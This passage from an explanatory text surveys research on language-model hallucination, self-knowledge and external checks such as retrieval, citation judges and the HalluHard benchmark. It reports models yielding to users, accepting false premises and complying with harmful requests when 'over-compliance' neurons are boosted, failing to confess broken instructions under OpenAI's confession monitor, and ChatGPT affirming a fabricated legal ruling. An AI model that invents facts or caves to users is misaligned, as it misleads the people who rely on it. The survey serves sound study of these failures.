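A check based on familiarity should fail when a question mentions someone familiar but asks for something the model doesn't know. Lindsey and colleagues found such a case when they asked Claude to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he didn't write.

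Several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed them strongly, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model eventually declined to answer. So the model apparently treated recognising Karpathy as a sign that it could name one of his papers. Once it had started to answer, a famous paper on deep learning was a reasonable guess.

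The model did decline to answer when Lindsey and colleagues asked about Josh Batson, who co-wrote the study. Turning up the "known answer" features made it hallucinate in this case too, and turning them up further strengthened the effect. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the circuits that determine whether the model treats a question as answerable may be separate from those that produce the answer. They leave open how the two come to conflict.

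The Karpathy error resembles a mistaken feeling of knowing in people, which also depends partly on familiarity. But a person with that feeling can still search for the fact, fail to find it and say so. Claude 3.5 Haiku started its answer without first writing out a search.

A preliminary result in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) shows that a model can also respond "I don't know" to a question it can answer. Researchers told Claude 3.5 Haiku that it was a preschool student and asked for the square root of 27. It responded that it didn't know and suggested playing with blocks. It correctly answered 3√3 when they told it that it was a graduate student or gave it no role.

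When the model played a preschooler, features connected with playing a child strengthened the "I don't know" response. So did a feature for problems that can't easily be solved. That feature was inactive for the square root of 25, a question the model was willing to answer as the preschooler. Anthropic asks readers to treat the result as tentative, like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. Still, the result would be hard to explain if the check responded only to what the model knows. The model's reply also depends on what the character it is playing would probably know.

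### Names a model recognises

Before the Claude study, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found signals of familiarity in Google's Gemma 2 models, as reported in *Do I Know This Entity?* They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if a model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and excluded the rest. These labels are imperfect, since a model can guess correctly about an unfamiliar entity or miss the facts tested about a familiar one.

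The researchers then used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. They scored each feature by the share of known names that activated it minus the share of unknown names that did, or the reverse. For example, a feature that responded to 90% of known names and 10% of unknown ones would score 0.8. The best features distinguished known names from unknown ones for all four kinds of entity and came from the model's middle layers. One that responded to unknown names was active for "Michael Joordan" and for a nonexistent Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine".

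Ferrando and colleagues tested whether these features affect behaviour by adding them to the model's internal activity while it read 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the Gemma 2 model with about 2 billion weights decline almost every question, while strengthening the "known" feature made it decline slightly less often. The model declined far fewer questions when they altered its weights so that it could no longer produce the "unknown" feature. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-weight Gemma model and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

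The "unknown" feature may interfere with recall as well as making the model more likely to decline to answer. When a model recalls a fact about somebody, parts of its later layers called attention heads collect information from the position of the name. The researchers found that strengthening the feature made these heads attend less to that position, even for a name the model knew.

The autoencoders were trained on the base model, before post-training had trained it to decline such questions, yet their features changed refusals in the chat model. Post-training therefore seems to have built on a familiarity signal the base model already had. Lindsey and colleagues' results fit this, since Claude guessed Batkin's sport outside a conversation but declined to guess inside one.

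### Neurons that predict hallucinations

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for signs of hallucination in individual neurons instead of features. They sampled several answers to each trivia question, labelled them right or wrong, and measured how much each neuron contributed while the model produced the answer. They then trained a classifier to predict which answers were wrong, using a method that gives most neurons a weight of zero. They called the neurons whose activity predicted wrong answers "H-neurons".

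In all six models tested, the classifier needed fewer than one neuron in a thousand. Although it was trained only on trivia, it also worked on biomedical questions and on most of the models' answers about invented things, such as who makes the medicine "volor pri octacap". These are the results for three of the models, compared with classifiers that used the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

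| Model | Trivia: random neurons | Trivia: H-neurons | Invented things: random neurons | Invented things: H-neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 62.0% | 76.9% | 56.9% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 65.2% | 83.6% | 58.2% | 95.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.1% | 70.1% | 50.6% | 43.1% |

Gao and colleagues' figures show that the classifier was right only 43.1% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B's answers about invented things. This is an exception to their claim that the H-neurons did better in every model and every test.

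Gao and colleagues also multiplied the activity of these neurons by factors from 0 to 3. Increasing it generally made the models accept false premises (such as that cats have feathers), follow misleading text, abandon right answers when a user objected, and comply with harmful requests. They conclude that the neurons encode "over-compliance", a tendency to give users what they ask for at the expense of truth or safety. This resembles the behaviour of the people in Petrocelli's experiment who explained a stranger's motives because they felt obliged to say something. Following misleading text is a doubtful measure of over-compliance, though, because a model that does it may be unfactual but is also being faithful to its source.

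The classifiers still predicted hallucinations when Gao and colleagues applied them to the corresponding base models, so the neurons probably acquired this role in pretraining, before developers trained the models to be helpful.

In September 2026, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues re-tested these claims in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, using Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical model from the same family. They asked each question ten times and kept only those that a model answered correctly all ten times or not at all. They then selected between two and nine neurons per model and dataset from about 348,000 candidates.

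The neurons again predicted errors. Gemma's discrimination scores, where 0.5 is chance, were 0.81 on trivia, 0.97 on biomedical questions and 0.63 on questions people had typed into a search engine. Cavus and colleagues say that the first two results exceed the original ones, but they compare scores above chance on this measure with gains in accuracy over random neurons, which are different measures. A classifier might also do well by detecting the kinds of question a model tends to get wrong, rather than anything about how the model made up an answer.

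The evidence that these neurons cause hallucinations was much weaker. Switching them off *lowered* Gemma's accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2% and MedGemma's on biomedical questions from 48.6% to 47.7%, both statistically significant drops. But switching off random neurons from the same layers also lowered Gemma's accuracy, to 48.2%, so more than half of its drop may not be specific to H-neurons. The scoring counted refusals as wrong answers, so some of the lost accuracy could also come from new refusals. That would fit the over-compliance explanation better than a rise in false answers would.

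Cavus and colleagues also found that the chosen neurons weren't unique. Of the 22 H-neurons from the three Gemma tests, 19 correlated above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the method hadn't chosen. A method that selects as few neurons as possible will pick one from such a group more or less arbitrarily. The selection changed considerably when they resampled the data. When they used a method that spreads weight across similar neurons, at most a quarter of the original choices stayed among the top-ranked ones.

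The internal activity of these models contains information about whether an answer is wrong, but hallucination isn't confined to a handful of neurons, so removing a few seems unlikely to stop it.

### Whether models know what they know

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested how well models can tell what they know by having a model propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was true. The largest models' estimates were fairly well calibrated when the questions were in the right format, and improved when the model was shown several of its own attempts before judging one.

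Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to estimate, before proposing an answer to a question, whether they would know it. This is closer to the feeling of knowing in people. The estimates rose appropriately when the prompt included a relevant document. They carried over partly to new kinds of question but were less well calibrated there, so a model that could judge its knowledge of trivia couldn't necessarily do the same for other subjects.

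Later evidence also points to partial self-knowledge. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature in a small Gemma chat model that was more active before wrong answers than before right ones, with a discrimination score of 0.73. In ordinary text, the feature responded to phrases such as a fire's cause remaining "under investigation". They measured it only on questions the model went on to answer, so when the model was wrong, the signal was present but didn't stop the model from answering.

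A model's statements about what it knows can be less reliable than its internal signals. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 whether it was sure it knew an entity, it leaned towards "yes" even for entities it had got every fact wrong about. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made "yes" only somewhat less likely for names it knew. This familiarity signal therefore had much less effect on what the model said about its knowledge than on whether it declined to answer.

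Yona and colleagues report scores of 0.70 to 0.85 for published methods, which suggests that this isn't limited to small models from 2024, although the methods and questions differ widely. Some methods ask the model for its confidence, and others estimate it from internal activity, token probabilities or the agreement between repeated answers.

### Training a model to hold back

Developers can train a model to use whatever signals it has about what it knows. For Llama 3, Meta generated factual questions from passages in the pretraining data, had the model answer each one several times, and checked the answers against the passages. When the answers to a question were consistently informative but wrong, Meta added a training example in which the model declined to answer. Meta wanted to match the model's answers to knowledge it already had instead of teaching it new facts.

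Reinforcement learning can reward a model more for abstaining than for answering wrongly. TruthRL, a method that Zhepei Wei and colleagues published in 2025, gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. This is Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule with a threshold of 50%. Wei and colleagues report that, across four sets of factual questions, TruthRL reduced hallucinations by 28.9% and improved their measure of truthfulness by 21.1% compared with ordinary reinforcement learning.

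Even with the reward, abstaining means losing some right answers. Suppose a model is well calibrated and 40% sure of each of 100 answers. It should decline all of them, which avoids 60 errors but also loses 40 right answers. Wei and colleagues warn that methods which only encourage abstention can make a model too cautious, so that it withholds answers it would have got right.

The number of right answers a model loses by declining more often depends on the model and the questions. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini gave almost as many right answers as o4-mini despite declining far more often, but the test was hard for both models. The model in Yona and colleagues' simulation was right much more often to begin with, so it had far more right answers to lose.

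Another approach rewards a model for both its answer and its stated confidence. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Mehul Damani and colleagues gave a model 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracted the squared difference between that score and its stated confidence. If 60% of its answers are right, the model gets the highest average reward by stating 60% confidence.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward if 60% are right |
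|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

On questions that require combining several facts, this training reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.37 to 0.03, with almost no change in accuracy. The model doesn't have to refuse any questions, because users can decide how much confidence is enough. But the training mainly improves calibration, and a model that is right 60% of the time could be well calibrated by giving 60% confidence to every answer, which wouldn't help a user decide which answers to check.

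In December 2025, OpenAI described "confessions", a check that comes after the answer. Researchers trained a version of GPT-5 to follow its reply with a report on whether the reply had obeyed its instructions. They rewarded the report only for honesty, and nothing it admitted could lower the reward for the reply. Across their tests, the model broke the instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. As OpenAI words it, this is a share of all cases, so a model that seldom broke instructions would also have a low figure, even if it never confessed.

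A confession comes too late to keep an unsupported statement out of the reply, but a developer could use it to withdraw or correct the reply before a user sees it. The confession also depends on the model detecting the fault. If the model took a shortcut, the text it produced may contain a record of that, but if it confidently gave the wrong birthday, it may have no sign of the error.

### Telling its own words from a user's

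A model in a long conversation also has to keep track of who said what. If it makes up a figure and later treats it as something the user supplied, it will build on its own mistake. Psychologists call this skill in people reality monitoring. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) adapts a psychologists' test of it for six open models from Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3.3 and 4 families.

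In each trial, the model either received a pair of words and had to copy the second, or received only the first word and had to supply the second itself. It then had to say whether the second word was external (given to it) or internal (its own), and rate its confidence from 1 to 6. In the first experiment, these questions came either in the same turn as the word pair or a few turns later.

All six models identified their own words correctly 100% of the time. This was fairly easy, because the word was still in the model's context, along with a prompt that didn't contain it. Their accuracy varied much more on words they had received. Llama 3.3 70B got all of these right when the questions came in separate turns, but the smallest Gemma model got only 47.9% right. A model that answers "internal" too often will score very well on its own words but badly on words it received.

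Some of the errors began earlier, when a model failed to copy the word it had received, which Ranjan and colleagues call a "reading hallucination". The smallest Gemma model did this in 63.2% of trials when everything came in one turn. If a model has replaced the user's word with its own, the question of where the word came from no longer has a clear right answer.

In the second experiment, the models worked through 10 or 20 word pairs before they had to say where any of the words came from. This time they were right about 66.4% of the words they had received but only 47.6% of their own. Without feedback on their answers, the difference was larger, 76.3% against 38.5%. Ranjan and colleagues point out that this fits Johnson and Raye's theory of human memory, in which perceived items carry more sensory and contextual detail than imagined ones.

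A simpler explanation is that the models tended to answer "external" when they couldn't distinguish the two sources. A model that always gave that answer would correctly attribute all of the user's words but none of its own. Ranjan and colleagues' separate measure of discrimination supports this explanation, since most of the models scored close to zero without feedback. One version of Gemma attributed all of its own words to the user in 376 of 400 conversations. The main exception was Llama 3.3 70B, which could distinguish the sources fairly well.

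The delay may not have been the only cause of the drop. The researchers left the limit on how much text a model can read at the software's default. If that limit was too short for the longer conversations, the model might have been unable to read the earliest word pairs, and no check could then recover them. Repeating the experiment with a limit long enough for the whole conversation would show whether this contributed to the drop.

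After the delay, the models' confidence was almost unrelated to whether they were right. On the six-point scale, it was 0.06 points higher for right judgments than for wrong ones without feedback, and 0.06 points lower with feedback. Confidence varied far more between models than between right and wrong judgments.

Feedback after each answer sometimes improved accuracy but made confidence less useful. In the shorter conversations, it helped Llama 3.3 70B tell its own words from the user's, but the model was then more confident in a right judgment than in a wrong one only about 34% of the time. This was partly because its confidence differed between the two sources. Feedback made the smallest Gemma model systematically swap the two labels, so it was often wrong about words it could evidently distinguish.

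### Owning up to a planted word

In Ranjan and colleagues' first experiment, a model could identify its own words by rereading the conversation. Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Anthropic, October 2025) tested whether a model also uses traces of its earlier internal activity. Lindsey showed Claude models a sentence about a crooked painting on a wall and inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", into their replies. He then asked whether they had meant to say the word. They usually replied that it was an accident.

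The model could have worked out from the text alone that "bread" wasn't its own word, since bread has nothing to do with the painting. So Lindsey repeated the test after adding the pattern of activity that represents "bread" to the model's processing of the text before the planted word. The visible conversation was the same, but the model was now more likely to accept the word as its own, and it sometimes invented a reason for having said it. Adding the pattern for an unrelated word didn't have this effect.

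This is fairly strong evidence that the judgment depended partly on earlier internal activity. The case resembles that of the people who defended a choice of photograph they hadn't made, except that here the experimenter had planted the intention as well as the result. But the ability was unreliable. In a related test, Lindsey inserted a concept and asked whether the model noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two models that did best, correctly detected the concept only about 20% of the time.

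### The case against any metacognition

Metacognition means monitoring and controlling one's own thinking, and deciding not to answer is a simple example. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, claim that language models "lack metacognition entirely". Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A language model learns which words tend to follow which others. It doesn't represent what is true.
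2. It draws true and false continuations from the same probabilities, and nothing inside it treats them differently.
3. It therefore has no internal signal of uncertainty, conflict or likely error.
4. When it writes "I'm not sure", it is producing likely words and not reporting such a signal.
5. It always has to produce an output, so it can't suspend judgment as a person can.
6. A larger model estimates the probabilities better but works in the same way, so hallucinations remain unavoidable.

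We can know that a language model learns from text and chooses words by probability without knowing what it computes to make those choices. Predicting text well may require keeping track of which names are familiar, and both Claude and Gemma do this.

Ferrando, Gao, Cavus and their colleagues found error signals inside models, which conflicts with the claim that nothing inside a model treats true and false continuations differently. These signals are imperfect and may partly reflect how hard a question is, but difficulty for the model also affects whether its answer will be right. If a model had no internal sign of likely error, a classifier shouldn't be able to predict its errors from its activity.

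Some of a model's expressions of doubt don't reflect what it knows. When Claude played a preschooler, the character said "I don't know" about a square root that Claude could give, and the confidence ratings in Ranjan and colleagues' delayed test were nearly useless. But Claude's apology for not knowing about Michael Batkin depended on a signal that the name was unfamiliar, and overriding that signal made Claude guess instead. Researchers therefore have to test case by case whether "I'm not sure" reflects anything inside the model.

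A language model always produces an output, but it can still withhold judgment, as a person does when she says "I don't know" in court. Training changes how often models do this. In Ranjan and colleagues' study, the largest model did no better than some smaller ones on several measures. This supports the view that size alone isn't enough, but it doesn't show that training and design can't help.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues could reply that these mechanisms only imitate metacognition, because the model is reacting to a familiar name instead of examining its knowledge. Lindsey and colleagues leave this possibility open, saying that the circuit might reflect deeper awareness or just a plausible guess about what the model is likely to know. But people also judge what they know from familiarity and from how easily an answer comes to mind. Excluding such inferences would rule out much of what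 psychologists study as metacognition.

In *Automatic minds*, Riva, Wiederhold and Mantovani (2025) take the more defensible view that models have some ability to monitor themselves, but that it is unreliable and poorly calibrated. They compare it with hypnosis. A hypnotised man told that his arm is heavy can correctly predict that he won't be able to lift it, without any wider understanding of his own abilities. A model's confidence might likewise come from how difficult a question looks. The preschooler's willingness to find the square root of 25 but not of 27 is a small example.

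At least in these experiments, the models don't lack checks entirely. They have some signals about their own knowledge and sometimes act on them. But people have an advantage that these experiments don't measure. A witness who is unsure can keep searching her memory, notice that two recollections conflict and change her mind before she speaks. Reasoning models can write out something similar before they answer, but that doesn't necessarily make them better at recognising when they don't know something.

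## Checks that come from outside the speaker

A witness who is sure of a false memory has no reason to hold it back, and a model that mistakes recognizing a name for knowing the answer will respond. Somebody or something else then has to stop or correct the statement. These checks can act before the speaker says anything, during the exchange or afterwards.

| When the check acts | On a person | On a language model |
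|---|---|---|
| Before | Rules about what one may assert, fear of a penalty, a timetable to hand | Instructions, penalties during training, documents supplied with the question |
| During | A listener who asks "How do you know?" | Search results, an error message from running code |
| After | Editing, peer review, correction, a fine | A citation checker, a second model as judge, a human reviewer |

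An early check can keep a false statement from reaching anyone, but it comes before there is a particular sentence to test. By the time a later check tests the sentence, people may already have believed it.

### What a speaker owes a listener

The philosopher Paul Grice argued in lectures at Harvard in 1967 that conversation works because people expect each other to cooperate. One of the expectations he listed, the maxim of quality, has two parts: a speaker shouldn't say what he believes to be false, and he shouldn't say things for which he lacks adequate evidence. The second part rules out even guesses that turn out to be right.

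Grice's maxim of quality can conflict with another of his maxims, that a speaker should give as much information as the listener needs. In one of his examples, two people are planning a trip through France, and one asks where a friend lives. The other says "somewhere in the South of France". That is too vague for planning a visit, but the listener can infer that the speaker doesn't know the town, since otherwise he would have named it. The inference works only if both of them assume that speakers follow the maxim of quality.

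In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Timothy Williamson defends the stricter rule that one should assert something only if one knows it. He points out that "How do you know?" is a fair reply to almost any assertion, even one like "The train leaves at 23:14", which doesn't mention knowledge. It also sounds absurd to add "but I don't know that it does". His other main example is a lottery with a million tickets. Before the result is announced, it would be odd to tell someone with one ticket flatly that it didn't win, because even overwhelming odds don't amount to knowledge.

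Grice's and Williamson's rules differ over false statements made on good evidence. A colleague who reads out this week's timetable, unaware that the operator moved the train that afternoon, meets Grice's demand for evidence but not Williamson's demand for knowledge, because nobody can know something false. Williamson replies that she has a good excuse for breaking his rule, while his critics think she did nothing that needs excusing. Jennifer Lackey adds the case of a teacher who privately believes in creationism but teaches evolution because she can see that the evidence favours it. The teacher doesn't believe what she says, so she doesn't know it, yet she seems to be doing her job properly.

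Experiments have given conflicting results on whether ordinary people think an assertion must be true. John Turri found in 2013 that participants mostly wanted assertions to be true, while Markus Kneer found in 2018 that they mostly accepted a false one if the speaker had good evidence for it. The dispute matters little for unsupported claims, since a rule requiring truth and a rule requiring good evidence both forbid speaking without grounds.

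A rule against making groundless claims restrains people only if they care about it or expect to suffer for breaking it. Students in Koriat and Goldsmith's experiment held back more answers when a mistake cost ten shekels. Writing such a rule into a model's instructions has some effect. When Li and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to use only the given text, its rate of silent corrections fell by more than half but not to zero.

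### Listeners on guard

*Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber et al., 2010) argues that people have a set of abilities for avoiding misinformation from others. Its evolutionary argument is that communication can last only if listeners are selective about what they believe. If they believed everything, speakers could exploit them so easily that listening would stop being worthwhile, and speakers would have no reason to talk to listeners who believed nothing.

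This vigilance covers both the source of a claim and its content. Listeners consider whether the speaker is competent on the subject and means well, and even children of three or four prefer to learn from someone who has been right before. When a claim conflicts with what listeners already believe, they have to reject it or change their minds, and which they do depends partly on how much they trust the speaker. Sperber and colleagues think people scrutinise only some of what they hear, much as people walking down a busy street pay little attention to strangers until one of them does something odd.

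People are poor at judging honesty from how someone talks. In 2006, Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled about 200 experiments and found that listeners correctly told lies from truths 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Even a perfect lie detector would miss confabulation, because the speaker is sincere. Listeners do better when they check what is said against their own beliefs, but they can't do this when they are asking about something they don't know, such as a stranger's birthday or the details of a court case.

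Vigilance towards a chatbot is even harder. Its competence varies from one question to the next, so a good answer about Einstein is weak evidence that its next answer, about an obscure court ruling, will be good. It writes equally smoothly about both, and readers tend to scrutinize smooth text less.

Asking "How do you know?" gives a speaker the chance to withdraw a claim, but it can also prompt more unsupported claims, as it did when Senator Baker pressed John Dean for Nixon's exact words. The models Gao and colleagues studied sometimes gave up right answers when a user objected. In the court case *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawyer asked ChatGPT whether a ruling the chatbot had invented was real, and it said yes. Looking up a ruling is a better test than asking the model about it.

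### How much reviewers catch

Publishers have people check what authors write. A magazine's fact-checker may phone the people in a story and ask to see documents. A scientific journal sends a manuscript to a few researchers in the same field, who advise the editor on whether to publish it. These peer reviewers can judge whether the conclusions follow from the reported data, but they can seldom tell whether the data are real because they don't see the laboratory.

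In 2008, Sara Schroter and colleagues measured how many errors reviewers for the *British Medical Journal* would catch. They planted nine major and five minor errors in each of three papers reporting medical trials. The journal removed the original authors' names and asked 607 reviewers to take part, according to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*. Between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on the failings of scientific publishing, reports that they found an average of 2.58 to 3.0 of the nine major errors, depending on the paper.

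A single reviewer caught about 29% of the errors, but journals usually ask more than one. If reviewers spotted errors independently at that rate, two would together find about half of them and three about 64%. The true figures are probably lower, because some errors are harder to see than others, so reviewers will tend to miss the same ones.

Reviewers seem to do no better with real errors than with planted ones, which might be unusually hard or easy to find. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a later study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of trials. Training hasn't helped much. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four trials of training, feedback and mentoring, with 616 reviewers, and found no effect on the quality of their reviews. The trials varied widely, so a modest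 benefit is still possible.

An author who expects hostile readers may take out a weak claim before anyone sees it. These studies can't detect that possible benefit of peer review because they plant errors in finished papers.

### Tools that check a model

The commonest external check on a language model is retrieval, which gives the model documents to work from. In its standard form, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), it works like this:

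1. The developer splits a collection of documents into passages, and a program turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. The program does the same to the user's question and picks the passages whose numbers are closest.
3. The software puts those passages in front of the model, together with the question.
4. The model writes an answer, usually with citations to the passages.

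A model with a web search tool writes the query itself, reads the results and decides whether to search again. Either way, retrieval can supply a birthday that the model's weights don't contain. It can also fetch the wrong passage or one that contains errors, and the model can misread the right one.

A citation checker tests the finished answer by finding out whether the cited work exists as described and whether it supports the claim. Looking up the title in a catalogue answers the first question in seconds, but to answer the second, a person or a program has to read the work.

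That reader is often a second language model acting as judge. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system. A model extracts each claim that has a citation attached. Another model writes up to five search queries in a row, stopping when it rates the evidence as sufficient. The system downloads the most promising sources, typically two web pages and a PDF, and keeps the most relevant 1,500 words or so. The judge then decides whether the reference is correct and whether the source supports the whole claim.

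To test the system, two postgraduate students checked more than 120 claims from ten answers about research papers, which took about ten hours. The students agreed with each other on 93.5% of the references and 92.5% of the judgments about content. The system matched their consensus on 97.0% of the references and 87.9% of the content judgments. SAFE, an older method that uses only search-result snippets, not the full text, matched 81.8% of the content judgments.

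Agreement figures like these overstate a judge's skill when most claims are unsupported. If 80% of the claims had been unsupported, a judge that rejected everything would have agreed with the students 80% of the time. Judges can do better when they are given examples. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes FaithJudge, which gives the judging model examples of errors that people have already marked. But a judge may share blind spots with the model it is judging.

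Checking a claim by running code depends much less on anyone's opinion. Fan and colleagues mention a program that calls pandas.read_jsonl, but pandas, a popular Python library, has no such function. A reader might miss the mistake, but the computer stops at that line with an error message, which the model can use to correct its code. Running code can also settle arithmetic questions, such as whether 9,677 is prime. But a program can run without errors and still do something the user didn't want. And if a model invents a package name, the installation may still succeed because an attacker has published harmful software under that name.

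Formal proof checking is the strictest of these checks. A model or a mathematician writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms and the rules of logic. The program can't check whether the formal statement means what the author thinks it means. In Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). Someone who forgot this could "prove" that a difference is never negative without showing anything about the quantity they cared about.

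| Check | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | What a document in the collection says | Whether the document is right, and whether the model read it properly |
| Looking up a citation | Whether the cited work exists | Whether the work supports the claim |
| A second model as judge | Whether a text supports a claim, most of the time | Close cases, and errors both models make |
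| Running code | Whether functions exist, calculations, whether a program passes its tests | Whether the program does what the user needs |
| Formal proof checking | Whether a formal statement follows from the axioms | Whether the statement says what its author meant |

The most reliable checks cover the narrowest range of claims. Most chatbot answers about history, medicine or the news can't be run or proved, so they depend on the checks in the first three rows.

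### HalluHard

Fan and colleagues built their benchmark to test models where looking things up is difficult. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Half of the research questions come from papers with only 5 to 30 citations. After the model answers, another model playing the user asks two follow-up questions, for three turns in total. Every question comes with an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

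The researchers used 100 of the opening questions for each of the three subjects with citations, and checked up to five claims per answer. For programming, they used all 200 questions and counted a whole answer as hallucinated if it contained any invented package, installation command or function call. Only two of the tested models had results both with and without web search.

| Share hallucinated | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with search | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search |
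|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research papers | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search helped a great deal in research and medicine. It didn't help GPT-5.2 with legal questions or Opus with programming. The rates rose slightly in both cases, but the increases were small enough that they could be due to chance.

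On the research questions, a claim counts as hallucinated if its reference is wrong or if the source doesn't support it. The most useful result comes from subtracting the claims with a wrong reference from all hallucinated claims, which leaves those that cite a real source that doesn't support them.

| Research questions | Wrong or invented reference | Real source that doesn't support the claim | Neither fault |
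|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 47.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 16.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 70.4% |

With search, both models gave about four fifths fewer wrong references. The share of all claims that misreported a real source halved for Opus and hardly changed for GPT-5.2. This slightly understates GPT-5.2's improvement, because far more of its claims cited a real source when it could search. Among the claims that did, the share that misreported the source fell from about 66% to 49%.

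Fan and colleagues suggest that the models often couldn't open the papers they found, because many were PDFs. They found that Claude cited encyclopedias more often than GPT-5.2, which cited more research papers. Some of Opus's lead may therefore come from choosing sources it could read.

The scoring is strict. On the legal questions, a reference fails if one detail, such as the year, is wrong, and a claim fails if its source supports only part of it. The instructions for the other subjects are similar. The judge might also miss a supporting sentence outside the 1,500 words it reads. On the other hand, claims without a citation aren't scored, so a model could invent things there without affecting its score. The percentages are better for comparing models and settings than for estimating how often an ordinary chatbot answer is wrong. The models all date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

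In all three subjects with citations, hallucinations became more common in later turns. Fan and colleagues think the models were building on their own mistakes. Depending on the model, between 4% and 20% of the wrong references from the first turn came up again. In programming, the rate fell in later turns, probably because the follow-up questions were narrower. Reducing the randomness of sampling made almost no difference.

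More reasoning had mixed effects. On legal questions, GPT-5.2 hallucinated 46.4% of its claims without reasoning and 25.7% with the most reasoning, but it did worse at the medium setting than at the low one. Opus stayed at about 45% at every setting. Models that reasoned more wrote longer answers with more claims, which gave them more chances to be wrong.

In a separate test of 350 short questions, the models declined to answer more often when a painting or paper didn't exist than when it was real but obscure. Fan and colleagues suspect that obscure things appear in the training data just enough to make a model guess. Claude made this mistake about Andrej Karpathy's papers, so an obscure topic needs looking up even if the model seems to recognise it.

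### Whether access to sources will solve the problem

There is good evidence that search could end hallucination on simple questions. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5-thinking with web search answers 95.1% of SimpleQA questions correctly. About 3% of the test's own answers are thought to be wrong, so there is little room for improvement. OpenAI has also measured errors in longer factual answers, including biographies. In its charts *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, the highest rate for any model on any of the three tests is 37.7% without browsing and 5.7% with it, although the first chart includes two models that the second leaves out.

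Questions like these mostly concern well-documented facts that a page states explicitly. Questions that require reading several sources and describing them correctly are harder. One test in Google's FACTS benchmark requires the model to base its answer on a document it is given. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* lists scores on this test of 69.6% for GPT-5, 69.0% for Gemini 3 Pro and 62.1% for Claude Opus 4.5. The same models scored between 73.2% and 83.8% when they had to find information by searching. The two sets of scores aren't directly comparable because the questions differ, but having the right document evidently doesn't guarantee a faithful answer.

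Varun Magesh and colleagues tested research tools that legal publishers had built on retrieval and, in some cases, advertised as free of hallucinated citations. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Magesh and colleagues published the study in 2025 but ran the tests in 2024, so the results cover early products.

HalluHard took most of its legal questions from that study and gave them to general-purpose models, which got about a third of their claims wrong even with search. The two figures measure different things, since one counts answers and the other counts single claims, but they give no evidence that newer models have solved the problem. Specialist tools still have it too. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, a product from the publisher of the legal database Westlaw, and the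 appeal court warned that the risk remains with tools from trusted providers.

Search largely makes up for facts missing from the model's weights. It does much less to keep the model from going beyond what its sources say. Better handling of PDFs would probably help with that, and so would a judge that reads each source before the user sees the answer. Sources can also be wrong. For many questions, such as why a stranger left an election race, nobody has published an answer, so the model still has to say that it doesn't know.

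### Who pays when a model is wrong

A person who keeps making things up may lose friends, a job or a court case, and expecting this makes people more careful. Developers can penalise a model's wrong answers during training, but once the model is in use, any punishment falls on a person or a company. The model can't pay a fine, and it won't remember in its next conversation that it was caught making something up.

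Companies have tried to avoid liability for what their chatbots say. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, though the airline's policy didn't allow this. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected that argument in 2024 and ordered Air Canada to compensate him.

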